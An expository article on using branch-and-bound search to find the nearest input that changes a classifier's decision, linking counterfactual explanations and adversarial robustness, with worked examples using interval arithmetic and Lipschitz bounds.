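# Branch-and-bound search for the nearest input that changes a classifier's decision

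## The nearest input that gets a different decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one decision from a finite list. A bank's model takes the entries on an application form and returns "approve" or "reject"; a postal service's model takes a scanned digit and returns a number from 0 to 9. The nearest alternative to an input is the closest input that gets a different decision, and the distance between the two is the decision distance. Branch-and-bound is a family of search procedures that can find both exactly. It splits the set of possible inputs into parts, works out how close an alternative in each part could be, and discards the parts that cannot contain a closer alternative than the best one found so far.

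### Inputs and distances

The search needs a bounded set of inputs, called the input space. For grey-scale images with m pixels and pixel values from 0 to 1, the input space is [0, 1]^m. The 28 × 28 handwritten digits in MNIST have m = 784. A set with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, like this one, is called a box. Application forms mix several types of feature. Income is continuous, the number of open loans is a whole number, and type of employment is a category with no order.

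A search that doesn't limit each feature to its valid values can return impossible inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For each student, they then searched for a nearby input whose predicted grade was average. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. They solved this by running the search with race fixed at 0, then at 1, and keeping the closer result. But the search still didn't limit the grade average to its scale, and a student with an average of 3.7 got an alternative with an average of −1.6.

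"Closest" also needs a definition, and three are common. We can compare them on the inputs (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), which differ by 0.3 in the first feature and 0.4 in the second.

- The L1 distance adds the absolute differences: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest single difference: 0.4.

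The choice of distance can change which input is nearest. Suppose (0.8, 0.5) also gets a different decision from (0.2, 0.5). The two differ by 0.6 in the first feature only, so their distance is 0.6 under L1, L2 and L∞. That makes (0.8, 0.5) nearer than the other candidate under L1 (0.6 against 0.7), but farther under L2 and L∞. L1 tends to favour changes to a few features, which are easier to explain. Under L∞, shifting every pixel of an image slightly counts no more than shifting one pixel by the same amount.

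The units of the features matter just as much. With race fixed and an unscaled squared L2 distance, the search by Wachter and colleagues changed one student's grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and exam score from 39.0 to 38.4. Halving the grade average counted as a small step because grade averages span only a few points. After they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the search changed the same student's grade average to 3.0 and exam score to 34.0. They recommend starting with an L1 distance that divides each difference by the feature's typical spread, then refining it for the task.

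### The problem as a minimisation

Write X for the input space, f for the classifier, d for the distance and x for the given input. The decision distance is

d*(x) = min { d(x, x′) : x′ in X and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

and a nearest alternative is any x′ that reaches this minimum. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, use the same definition under the name "decision boundary distance". The number carries a guarantee about a whole region: every input strictly closer to x than d*(x) gets the same decision as x.

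An input x may have several nearest alternatives, all at the same distance d*(x). Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, point out that such ties arise notably under L1 and L∞. If f gives every input in X the same decision, there is no alternative, and the usual convention sets d*(x) to infinity.

### Two research communities, one problem

The problem has two separate origins. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest L2 change that would make an image classifier return a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The changes they found were so small that people could hardly see them. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and researchers later named the smallest such change the minimum adversarial distortion. Researchers in this line of work want to know how small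 a change can fool a model.

Wachter and colleagues came to this problem from data-protection law. Their example is an applicant who learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have secured it. This kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation, gives the applicant something to act on or contest without requiring the bank to reveal how its model works. Wachter and colleagues also described the smallest adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) formulates counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as the same optimisation problem. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and bound the distance between their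 answers when they are not.

Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual only has to get a different decision from the original input. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original, but an adversarial example need only be close enough to serve its purpose. In his loan example, the counterfactual is that the applicant would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer loan. The adversarial example is the applicant listing two pets she does not own because owning pets happens to make the model more likely to approve a loan.

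*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) minimises distortion over inputs whose decision differs from the true label of x, whereas the formula above uses the decision f(x). The two minima are equal if the classifier gets x right. If it gets x wrong, x itself meets the paper's condition, so the paper's minimum distortion is zero, however far away the nearest input with a different decision is.

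Each community also adds its own conditions. In the adversarial setting, the new decision is usually required to be a particular label or one of a set, called the target. For a digit classifier, the decision distance is the smallest of the distances to the nine other digits. Counterfactuals also need a target when there are more than two outcomes, since the nearest different decision could be another kind of refusal, which few applicants would care about. Limits on what a person can change are more typical for counterfactuals. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of age, which can only go up. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) fixes immutable features and allows raising a feature to be penalized differently from lowering it.

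If the distance measure stays the same, each such condition removes candidates, so the minimum distance can only stay the same or grow. If no permitted change alters the decision, there is no minimum. Many researchers also add a plausibility constraint, which requires the alternative to resemble real data. This constraint is especially important for images because, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) observes, an adversarial image often changes the decision and stays close to the original but explains nothing to a human viewer.

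### The yes-or-no version

A related problem is to decide whether any alternative lies within a fixed radius r of x. If none does, the decision stays the same within r, and the classifier is locally robust at x for that radius. Any alternative within r is a counterexample to this property. Mohammadi and colleagues write the nearest-counterfactual problem in both forms. A binary search over r that solves the yes-or-no problem at each step finds the distance to the nearest alternative, to any desired precision.

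The two forms still measure different things. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish the mean minimum distortion over a set of test inputs from the share of test inputs for which no change within a fixed bound causes an error. For example, suppose two classifiers are right on the same three test inputs, the first with decision distances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, and the second with a distance of 0.12 on all three. The first has the larger mean distance, 0.20 against 0.12, but at a radius of 0.1 it is robust on only one of the inputs, while the second is robust on all three. The comparison at a fixed radius is the relevant one when the largest change an attacker can make is known, and it doesn't require the exact distances.

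### Why finding an alternative is not enough

Suppose there is a single feature between 0 and 1, the given input is 0.5, and the classifier returns the other decision on two intervals, from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 1. The nearest input with the other decision is 0.3, at distance 0.2. A search that starts by moving right will settle at 0.9, at distance 0.4. From there, a small step right increases the distance, and a small step left returns to the original decision. The point 0.9 is therefore a local optimum, and a search that checks only nearby inputs will not find the global optimum at 0.3.

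Methods that follow the slope of a neural network's output have this problem. Szegedy and colleagues replaced their original problem with one that balances the size of the change against the network's loss on the target label. This would give an exact answer if the loss were convex (having a single valley), but neural networks are not convex in general, so the result is approximate. Wachter and colleagues restarted their search from several random points and kept the best result, which helps but does not guarantee that they found the nearest input.

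Any input x′ that gets a different decision provides an upper bound on d*(x). The minimum is taken over all such inputs, so d*(x) is at most d(x, x′). A better search can tighten this bound, but it cannot supply a lower bound, because "d*(x) is at least 0.2" is a claim about every input within 0.2 of x, and with a continuous feature there are infinitely many of those. A failed search also does not prove that no alternative exists.

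In practice, the upper bound is much looser for some models than for others. Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven heuristic attacks on small neural networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and compared the results with exact distances. The pool overestimated by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average, which is close enough for many purposes. Khouna and colleagues tested heuristics on random forests of 100 decision trees, which classify an input by combining the trees' votes. The worst average was 4.8 times the optimal distance. One method, Feature Tweaking, found no valid counterfactual for 93% of the queries on one medical dataset, although one existed every time. Part of the reason is probably that a forest's output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. The neural network figures come from networks small enough for an exact method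 to supply the comparison, and they may not hold for larger ones.

If the distance is inflated, a loan applicant is advised to change more than necessary. Khouna and colleagues add that this can be unfair, since the inflation can vary from one applicant to the next. An alternative that isn't the nearest also gives less information about the classifier. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call a nearest alternative a strong counterfactual and any other alternative a weak one. They prove that if the classifier could be an arbitrarily complex function, a weak counterfactual places no restriction on its decisions for a fresh random sample of inputs. A strong counterfactual does restrict them, because every input closer to x must get the same decision as x.

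### When there is no nearest input

The definition above assumes that a nearest input exists, but there may not be one. Suppose a model approves every income strictly greater than £40,000, and the applicant earns £30,000. An extra £10,000.01 is enough, and so is any smaller amount above £10,000, but exactly £10,000 is not. The distance to an approved income can be arbitrarily close to £10,000 but never equal to it, so there is no minimum. The set of approved incomes is called open at that end because it does not include its boundary, £40,000.

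Whether a nearest input with a different decision exists depends on which decision applies at the boundary. In Mohammadi and colleagues' setting, the classifier approves an applicant when the score is zero or more. If the score varies continuously with the input, a rejected applicant has a nearest approval, provided the input space contains one, because inputs on the boundary are approved. An approved applicant generally has no nearest rejection, because rejected inputs can get ever closer to the boundary without reaching it. Decision trees have the same asymmetry at every split when they send values up to and including a threshold left and larger values right.

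Strictly speaking, this difficulty does not arise on a real computer. Marro and Lombardi work with input spaces in which every input fits in a fixed number of bits, as image files and standard floating-point numbers do. Such a space is finite, so if any input gets a different decision, there is a nearest one. But search procedures commonly treat features as continuous because this makes their bounds easy to compute, so they still have to handle inputs on the decision boundary.

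One repair is to replace the minimum with the infimum, the largest number that no alternative's distance falls below. In the example, the infimum is £10,000. Khouna and colleagues define the distance from an input to a decision region as this infimum. Günther and colleagues accept the boundary point itself as the answer, provided that going any further in the same direction changes the decision. They concede that returning a point with the same decision as x may look odd, but it is still guaranteed that no input closer to x has a different decision. That guarantee is enough for measuring robustness, but the boundary point fails as advice, because the applicant who raises her income to exactly £40,000 is refused again.

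The other repair is to require a small margin. Parmentier and Vidal make any feature that crosses a tree's threshold from below go past it by a small constant ε. The search then returns an input that does get a different decision, but the distance is slightly larger, by ε if there is one threshold to cross. A fixed margin can also make the search miss valid inputs. If the model approves only incomes above £40,000 and up to £40,000.50, a search with a £1 margin will skip that range and report something farther away, or nothing.

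## How branch-and-bound searches and prunes

Individual alternatives give only upper bounds on the decision distance. To get a lower bound, branch-and-bound computes bounds that hold for every input in a box.

### The procedure

The search keeps a queue of boxes it still has to deal with, and an incumbent, which is the nearest alternative found so far. At the start, the queue holds one box, the whole input space. There is no incumbent yet, so its distance counts as infinity. The search then repeats four steps:

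1. Take a box from the queue and split it into two smaller boxes that together contain all its inputs.
2. For each new box, bound the classifier's output. If the bound proves that every input in the box gets the original decision, discard the box, because it contains no alternative.
3. For each box that remains, compute a lower bound on the distance to any alternative in it. Also test one input from the box, such as the one nearest to the given input. If it gets a different decision and is closer than the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent.
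4. Discard the box if its lower bound equals or exceeds the incumbent's distance, because every alternative in it is too far away to be an improvement. Otherwise, put the box in the queue.

A new incumbent can also rule out boxes that are already in the queue. The search stops when the queue is empty, and the incumbent is then a nearest alternative. If there is no incumbent, every input in the space gets the same decision.

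The subproblem for each box is to find the nearest alternative inside it. These subproblems form a tree, with the whole input space at the root and the two halves of each split box below it. Discarding a box also removes all the subproblems that splitting it would have created, which is why researchers call this step pruning.

Lower bounds usually come from a relaxation, an easier problem that contains every solution of the original one. The simplest relaxation here drops the requirement that the decision change and finds the nearest input in the box. No input in the box that changes the decision can be closer. *Branch and Bound Algorithms* (Clausen, 1999) adds that if the relaxation's solution also satisfies the dropped conditions, it solves the original subproblem. So if the nearest input in a box gets a different decision, the box needs no further search.

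### Origins in integer programming

Branch-and-bound grew out of planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. An oil company can safely round 1,000.3 barrels to 1,000, but a plan that needs 4.3 tankers may not work with 4. Laporte (2023) recounts in *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* that Land and Harcourt met such a problem while working on refinery planning for British Petroleum. They had no computer, so they agreed with the company to set the problem aside and look for a general algorithm.

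*An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems* (Land and Doig, 1960) presented the algorithm. It first solves a relaxation of the problem, in which every quantity can be fractional. If the quantities that must be whole come out whole, the solution is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm picks one that came out fractional and creates a subproblem for each whole number it could take. Most current versions follow a 1965 refinement and create only two subproblems, such as "4 tankers or fewer" and "5 tankers or more". Problems of this kind are now called mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problems, and Laporte notes that the two most popular commercial solvers for them, CPLEX and Gurobi, are both based on Land and Doig's method.

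Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, credits three groups with the method. Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne described its components in 1957 but left users to combine them. Willard Eastman's 1958 thesis contained a complete algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The name "branch and bound" first appeared in 1963, in a paper on the same problem by John Little and three colleagues.

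### A search over 64 inputs

Suppose a classifier takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 7, so there are 64 possible inputs. It returns "approve" if x times y is at least 12. The given input is (1, 1), which the classifier rejects, and we measure distance in L1.

The largest product in a box is the product of its two upper limits, so if that is below 12, the box contains no approvals. The lower bound on distance is the L1 distance from (1, 1) to the nearest input in the box, and the search tests that input. For example, in the box with x from 4 to 7 and y from 0 to 3, the largest product is 7 × 3 = 21, and the nearest input is (4, 1), at distance 3.

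The search always splits the box with the smallest lower bound, choosing the oldest if there is a tie. It halves the box's longer side. If the sides are equal, it halves the one with the smaller upper limit, or x if those are equal too. The table lists every box in the order the search creates them.

| Box | x | y | Largest product | Lower bound on distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 0–7 | 49 | 0 | Split into 2 and 3 |
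| 2 | 0–3 | 0–7 | 21 | 0 | Split into 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 4–7 | 0–7 | 49 | 3 | Split into 6 and 7 |
| 4 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 9 | 0 | Prune: no approvals |
| 5 | 0–3 | 4–7 | 21 | 3 | Split into 8 and 9 |
| 6 | 4–7 | 0–3 | 21 | 3 | Split into 10 and 11 |
| 7 | 4–7 | 4–7 | 49 | 6 | New incumbent (4, 4) at distance 6. Prune: nothing closer here |
| 8 | 0–1 | 4–7 | 7 | 3 | Prune: no approvals |
| 9 | 2–3 | 4–7 | 21 | 4 | Split into 12 and 13 |
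| 10 | 4–7 | 0–1 | 7 | 3 | Prune: no approvals |
| 11 | 4–7 | 2–3 | 21 | 4 | Split into 14 and 15 |
| 12 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 15 | 4 | Split into 16 and 17 |
| 13 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 21 | 6 | Prune: no closer than the incumbent at 6 |
| 14 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 15 | 4 | Split into 18 and 19 |
| 15 | 6–7 | 2–3 | 21 | 6 | Prune: no closer than the incumbent at 6 |
| 16 | 2 | 4–5 | 10 | 4 | Prune: no approvals |
| 17 | 3 | 4–5 | 15 | 5 | New incumbent (3, 4) at distance 5. Prune: nothing closer here |
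| 18 | 4–5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | Prune: no approvals |
| 19 | 4–5 | 3 | 15 | 5 | Prune: no closer than the incumbent at 5 |

A single multiplication gives a bound that rules out all 16 inputs in box 4, including (1, 1) and its closest neighbours. All 16 inputs in box 7 are approvals, but none is closer than (4, 4), so the search can prune the box without checking the rest.

The queue is empty after 19 boxes, which proves that the decision distance is 5. We can check this by hand. Any approved input has x and y of at least 1, so its distance from (1, 1) is x + y − 2. If that distance were 4 or less, x + y would be at most 6 and the product at most 9.

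The input (4, 3), in box 19, is also an approval at distance 5. The search still prunes that box because it needs to find only one nearest alternative. *Branch and Bound Methods* (Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani, 2003) uses a slightly weaker pruning rule that discards a box only if its lower bound is strictly greater than the best value found, so the remaining boxes contain every optimal solution.

### Why the answer is correct

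At any moment, each input is in either a queued box or a discarded one. A discarded box contains no alternative closer than the incumbent at the time it was discarded, and later incumbents can only be closer. Once the queue is empty, every input is in a discarded box, so no alternative is closer than the final incumbent. This argument assumes that the bounds are valid, splitting loses no inputs, and the search ends.

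**The bounds are valid.** Suppose the search above took the boxes in the same order but pruned by the distance to a box's centre instead of to its nearest input. The centres of boxes 9 and 11 are both 6 away from (1, 1). With (4, 4) as the incumbent, the search would prune both boxes, along with (3, 4) and (4, 3). The queue would then be empty, and the search would wrongly report 6 as the proven minimum, with nothing in its output to reveal the mistake.

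**Splitting loses no inputs.** Dividing 0–7 into 0–3 and 4–7 covers every whole number, but if x and y were continuous, it would omit the values between 3 and 4. The nearest approval would then be at x = y = √12 (about 3.46), at a distance of about 4.93. The search would miss it because it is in that gap, and would still return 5.

The search always ends if there are finitely many inputs, because each split produces smaller boxes and a box with a single input needs no further splitting. With continuous inputs, the search may never end. In the continuous version of the example, with splits that leave no gaps, the limits of the boxes are always fractions. Since √12 is irrational, the search never tests the exact optimum. The box containing the optimum always has a lower bound slightly below 4.93 and the incumbent is always slightly above it, so the two get closer but never meet.

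Nau, Kumar and Kanal (1984) show in *General Branch and Bound, and Its Relation to A\*, and AO\** that each round of splitting and pruning preserves at least one optimal solution, so the procedure returns an optimal solution if it terminates. They treat termination, which depends on the problem, as a separate question. A search that never terminates gives no final answer, which is less harmful than the wrong answer that an invalid bound or a careless split can produce.

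The usual remedy is to stop once the lower and upper bounds are within a chosen tolerance ε. Boyd and colleagues prove that, when minimising a function over a continuous box, a search that always splits the box with the lowest bound gets there in finitely many steps. They assume that the bounds for a box come together as its sides shrink. The proof goes like this:

- After enough splits, at least one box must have a very small volume, because all the boxes share a fixed total volume.
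- The search always halves a longest side, so boxes never become much longer in one direction than in another. A box with a small volume therefore has short sides.
- The box that was split to make it was also small, so that box's own bounds were already within ε of each other. It also had the lowest bound in the queue at the time, so the overall bounds were within ε too.

The proof depends on the rule about the longest side. If the continuous version of the example halved only x, every box would become a thin strip with y running from 0 to 7. The nearest input in each strip would have y = 1, and since x is at most 7, the classifier would reject it. The search would run forever without finding an approved input, and its lower bound would never pass 0.72.

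### Stopping early

A search that runs out of time still gives upper and lower bounds on the decision distance. The upper bound is the incumbent's distance. The lower bound is the smallest lower bound in the queue, or the incumbent's distance if that is smaller. The difference between the upper and lower bounds is the optimality gap.

In the example, after box 7 the incumbent, (4, 4), is at distance 6 and the smallest lower bound in the queue is 3, so the gap is 3. After box 11, the lower bound rises to 4. If the search stopped there, we would know that (4, 4) is at most 2 farther away than the nearest approval and that no input closer than 4 is an approval, which is enough to answer the yes-or-no question for a radius of 3. After box 17, the distance to the nearest approval is known to be between 4 and 5, and after box 19 the gap is zero.

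The gap can take a long time to close. Boyd and colleagues give an example from control theory with five continuous variables. The search pruned nothing until about iteration 100. By about iteration 1,000, it had pruned 82% of the volume and the gap had fallen to 0.0155. Reducing the gap to 0.001 took roughly another thousand iterations.

### Which box to split next

The example uses best-first order, which always takes the box with the smallest lower bound. Depth-first order takes one of the deepest boxes in the tree, so it follows one line of splits to its end before returning to the others. Both orders give a correct answer, but they can differ in how much work and memory they need.

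Clausen calls a subproblem critical if its lower bound is below the optimal value. The distance bound can never prune such a subproblem, even if the search already has the optimal solution. In the example, all nine boxes that the search splits have lower bounds of 4 or less, and the product bound cannot rule out an approval in any of them. Any order would have to split these nine and would create exactly the same 19 boxes. Even starting with (3, 4) as the incumbent would save nothing, and the search spends most of its work proving that no closer approval exists.

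The search order matters if the splitting rule is changed to halve x at every tie. Best-first search then needs 21 boxes. One of them has x from 6 to 7 and y from 0 to 3. Its lower bound is 5, but its nearest input, (6, 1), is not an approval. Best-first search finds an approval at distance 5 before it gets to this box, so it never splits the box. A depth-first search that reaches the box with an incumbent at distance 6 will split it unnecessarily.

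Best-first order avoids this kind of waste. *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual* (2019) cites a proof by Achterberg that, when the choice of variable to split on is fixed, some best-first order solves the problem with the fewest possible subproblems. But its queue can take up an enormous amount of memory. Clausen describes a problem of assigning 20 facilities to 20 locations that produces about 360 million critical subproblems. Depth-first order stores at most as many subproblems as the number of levels in the tree times the number of children per split. *Disjunctive Branch-and-Bound for Certifiably Optimal Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2023) recommends best-first order until memory runs short, then depth-first order.

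The theoretical advantage doesn't always hold in practice. Clausen reports an experiment on assignment problems in which depth-first order was faster in every case and computed fewer bounds. The explanation was that practical programs run extra tests on each subproblem, which the theory leaves out. Search orders designed for neural networks are covered later, with the rules for choosing what to split.

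### Enumeration, grids, local search and A*

Exhaustive enumeration tests every input, so it gives the same guarantee as branch-and-bound. For 64 inputs it would be adequate, since bounding 19 boxes takes about as much arithmetic as 64 multiplications. But if x and y run from 0 to 63, there are 4,096 inputs to enumerate, while the same branch-and-bound search needs only 31 boxes because it discards the distant regions in a few large pieces.

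The bounds account for all of this reduction in work. Suppose the distance bound were 0 for every box with more than one input, and the product bound were always 49. Both bounds would be valid, but neither would ever prune such a box. The search would split down to the 64 single inputs and create 127 boxes, which is more work than enumeration. The number of inputs can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a search with weak bounds requires a great deal of computation in high dimension.

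Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute. Clausen measured this trade-off on the problem of dividing a network into halves so that the connections cut have the lowest total weight. One program used a quick, moderately good bound, and the other used a slow, tight one. On a network with 70 nodes, the program with the quick bound finished in 188 seconds, compared with 1,143 for the other. On a network with 100 nodes, it needed about 5.1 million bound calculations and 8,825 seconds, while the program with the tight bound needed 3,664 calculations and 3,462 seconds.

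Grid sampling tests regularly spaced inputs and ignores those in between. Testing only even values of x and y in the example would give a best distance of 6, at (4, 4), (2, 6) or (6, 2), and would miss (3, 4). A grid can give a guarantee if the search computes bounds for each whole cell instead of testing single inputs, but Boyd and colleagues point out that the number of cells grows rapidly as the grid gets finer. Branch-and-bound uses small boxes only where the bounds on large ones are inconclusive, although in the worst case it ends up with the full grid.

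Local search can get stuck at a local optimum, such as (2, 6) in the example if each step changes x or y by 1, and it can't prove that nothing is closer. But it can help branch-and-bound by providing a good incumbent at the start, which can allow earlier pruning. For the assignment problems, Clausen used a heuristic that took less than 1% of the running time and found an optimal solution before the main search began, so the rest of the time was spent proving that solution optimal.

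A* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. It repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest estimated total length, which is the length so far plus a lower bound on the length remaining. Nau and colleagues prove that A* is a special case of best-first branch-and-bound in which each partial path represents the set of all its possible completions, and the estimated total is the lower bound for that set. When two partial paths reach the same point, A* also prunes the longer one, because any way of completing one would also complete the other. The box search has no such duplicates to prune, because the two boxes from a split have no inputs in common.

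## Bounding a classifier over continuous inputs

Pruning only saved work in the example with 64 whole-number inputs, because the search could have tested them all. When features are continuous, each box contains infinitely many inputs, so the search needs a bound to rule them all out. Suppose a classifier computes a score and approves any input whose score reaches a threshold. To discard a box, the search must prove that the score stays below the threshold everywhere in it. Interval arithmetic bounds the score using its formula. Lipschitz bounds require only the scores of some tested inputs and a limit on how fast the score can change.

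### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d], then:

- u + v lies in [a + c, b + d].
- u − v lies in [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when u is as small and v as large as possible.
- u × v lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

A computer applies these rules to each step of a formula in turn. The result is a range that contains every value the formula takes on the box, provided the computer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Functions such as the exponential and the sine have similar rules, so the method works for almost any expression a computer can evaluate. Kearfott's *Interval Computations* traces early forms of the method to 1924 and 1931, and its modern development to R. E. Moore's dissertation.

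The worked example in the previous section used the product rule to bound xy on each box. Those bounds hold for real values as well as whole ones. They are also exact, because x and y each appear once in the formula. The same goes for a simple credit score that adds up weighted features.

If a variable appears more than once, the range can come out too wide. Take x − x² with x from 0 to 1, whose true range is [0, 0.25]. Here x² lies in [0, 1], so the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1]. The value 1 would require the first x to be 1 and the second to be 0, and nothing in the rule excludes that. PyUncertainNumber's *Interval dependency*, a page of documentation for a Python library, compares three ways of writing the same function:

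| Formula | Range computed for x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | [0, 0.25] |

The last version gives the true range because x appears only once. Most classifiers can't be rewritten this way. In a neural network, for instance, each input feeds many neurons whose outputs later recombine.

### How splitting shrinks the error

An overestimate can't make the search discard a box wrongly, but it can stop the search from discarding a box that contains no alternative. Suppose the threshold for x − x² is 0.4. The function never reaches 0.4, but the range [−1, 1] includes it, so the search has to split the box. The two halves give [−0.25, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0.75], which combine to [−0.5, 0.75]. Quarters give a combined range of [−0.25, 0.5], ten equal pieces give [−0.1, 0.35], and a hundred give [−0.01, 0.26]. Ten pieces are therefore enough to rule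 out 0.4 for every real number between 0 and 1.

In each case, the combined range is too wide at each end by exactly the width of one piece. *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) states more generally that, under mild conditions, the error is at most a constant times the width of the interval. It also credits Moore with examples in which rewriting the function in centred form makes the error shrink with the square of the width.

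The centred form adds a correction to the function's value at the interval's midpoint c. For x − x², it is c − c² + (x − c)(1 − c − x). On the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, the original formula gives [0.15, 0.34] and the centred form gives [0.24, 0.255], while the true range is [0.24, 0.25]. On the interval from 0.49 to 0.5, which is ten times narrower, the centred form's error falls a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.00005.

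The advantage can disappear on wide boxes. Kearfott bounds x(x − 1) on [0, 1], where the true range is [−0.25, 0]. The product rule gives [−1, 0]. Using the value at 0.5 and the range of the slope gives [−0.75, 0.25], which is just as wide. Both ranges are valid, so a search that has time to compute both can use their overlap, [−0.75, 0].

### Lipschitz bounds

Kearfott's calculation from a value and a slope is an example of a Lipschitz bound. A score s has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two inputs p and q,

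|s(p) − s(q)| ≤ K × d(p, q).

The classifier's score s changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the score at p is below the threshold t, then every input that reaches t is at least (t − s(p)) / K away from p. The search can therefore exclude every input closer than that after evaluating the score only at p.

We can try this on the rule "approve if xy is at least 12", with x and y now real numbers from 0 to 7. A change in x changes the product by y times as much, and y is at most 7. The same holds with x and y swapped, so K = 7 under the L1 distance. At (1, 1) the product is 1 and must rise by 11, so no approved point is closer to it than 11/7, or about 1.57. This one evaluation rules out about 9% of the square.

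The true decision distance, given earlier, is about 4.93. The lower bound of 1.57 is loose because K = 7 is the slope along the far edges of the square, where it is steepest, while the slope near (1, 1) is only about 1. A smaller region can have a smaller constant. Within a distance of 2.85 from (1, 1), neither x nor y exceeds 3.85, so K = 3.85 is valid there. The product can then rise by at most 3.85 × 2.85, or about 10.97, just short of the required 11. This raises the lower bound to 2.85 without another evaluation.

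As Kearfott points out, interval arithmetic often gives sharper bounds than Lipschitz constants, and its bounds are usually easier to derive. But it requires the score's formula, while a Lipschitz bound works for any score the search can evaluate, provided a valid Lipschitz constant K is available.

### The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm

In 1972, Piyavskii and Shubert independently published search methods based on this kind of bound, Piyavskii's in *A certain algorithm for seeking the absolute extremum of a function*. According to *Extension of Piyavskii's Algorithm*, Piyavskii had first published the method in 1967, and it was the first algorithm for global optimisation with a Lipschitz constant.

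To find the maximum of a function f on an interval, the algorithm first evaluates f at a few points. Each tested point y gives an upper bound of f(y) + K|x − y| on f at every other point x. Taking the lowest of these bounds at each x gives a zigzag curve that f can't rise above. The algorithm evaluates f where the curve is highest, which lowers the curve there, and repeats this until the curve's highest peak is within a tolerance ε of the best value found.

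For x − x² on [0, 1], the slope is never steeper than 1, so K = 1. The function is 0 at both ends, so the roof has a single peak of 0.5 in the middle. Evaluating the function at x = 0.5 gives 0.25 and leaves two peaks of 0.375, at x = 0.375 and x = 0.625. These three evaluations prove that the function stays below the threshold of 0.4. Evaluating it under both peaks lowers the roof to about 0.305, so five evaluations prove that the maximum lies between 0.25 and 0.305.

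This is branch-and-bound in best-first order. The gaps between neighbouring tested points are the subproblems, and the peak over each gap is its bound.

The method is efficient in one dimension. *On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm* proves that Piyavskii's algorithm needs at most 2n + 1 iterations to bound the maximum to within ε, where n is the number the best possible algorithm needs. Devroye (1978), in *Progressive global random search of continuous functions*, reports Shubert's finding that the method needs far fewer evaluations than a uniform grid.

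With more features, finding the highest peak itself becomes a hard problem. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, relate it to dividing the space into regions according to the nearest tested point, which can take time exponential in the number of dimensions. Some later algorithms avoid this by dividing the space into boxes and giving each box a constant upper bound. These bounds are easier to compute but looser, and Bouttier and colleagues conjecture that using them requires noticeably more evaluations.

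The method works only if K is a true upper limit on the function's steepness. Bouttier and colleagues explain why no algorithm can determine when to stop if K is estimated from the steepest slope between tested points. The function might be flat except for one tall, narrow spike between two of those points, and no finite set of evaluations can rule out such a spike unless something limits its steepness in advance. For example, x − x² equals 0 at both 0 and 1, so an estimate from those two points would be K = 0. The roof would then be flat at 0, and the search would stop and wrongly report a maximum of 0.

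### Boxes on the decision boundary

Even with perfect bounds, the search can't decide some boxes, however small they get. Suppose the search for the nearest approval to (1, 1) keeps halving the sides of the square. The table shows, at successive sizes, the box that contains the nearest approval, which is at x = y = √12.

| Side of box | Limits of x and y | Range of xy | Distance to lowest corner | Distance to highest corner |
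|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1.75 to 3.5 | 3.06 to 12.25 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.4375 | 3.0625 to 3.5 | 9.38 to 12.25 | 4.13 | 5.00 |
| 0.109 | 3.3906 to 3.5 | 11.50 to 12.25 | 4.78 | 5.00 |
| 0.027 | 3.4453 to 3.4727 | 11.87 to 12.06 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| 0.007 | 3.4590 to 3.4658 | 11.96 to 12.01 | 4.92 | 4.93 |

The interval bounds on xy are exact in every row, and each range includes values on both sides of 12, so each box contains both approvals and rejections. No better bound could change the result. Splitting such a box separates the two decisions completely only if the boundary runs along the cut. That can happen with decision trees, whose boundaries are thresholds on single features, but a curved boundary always leaves some boxes undecided.

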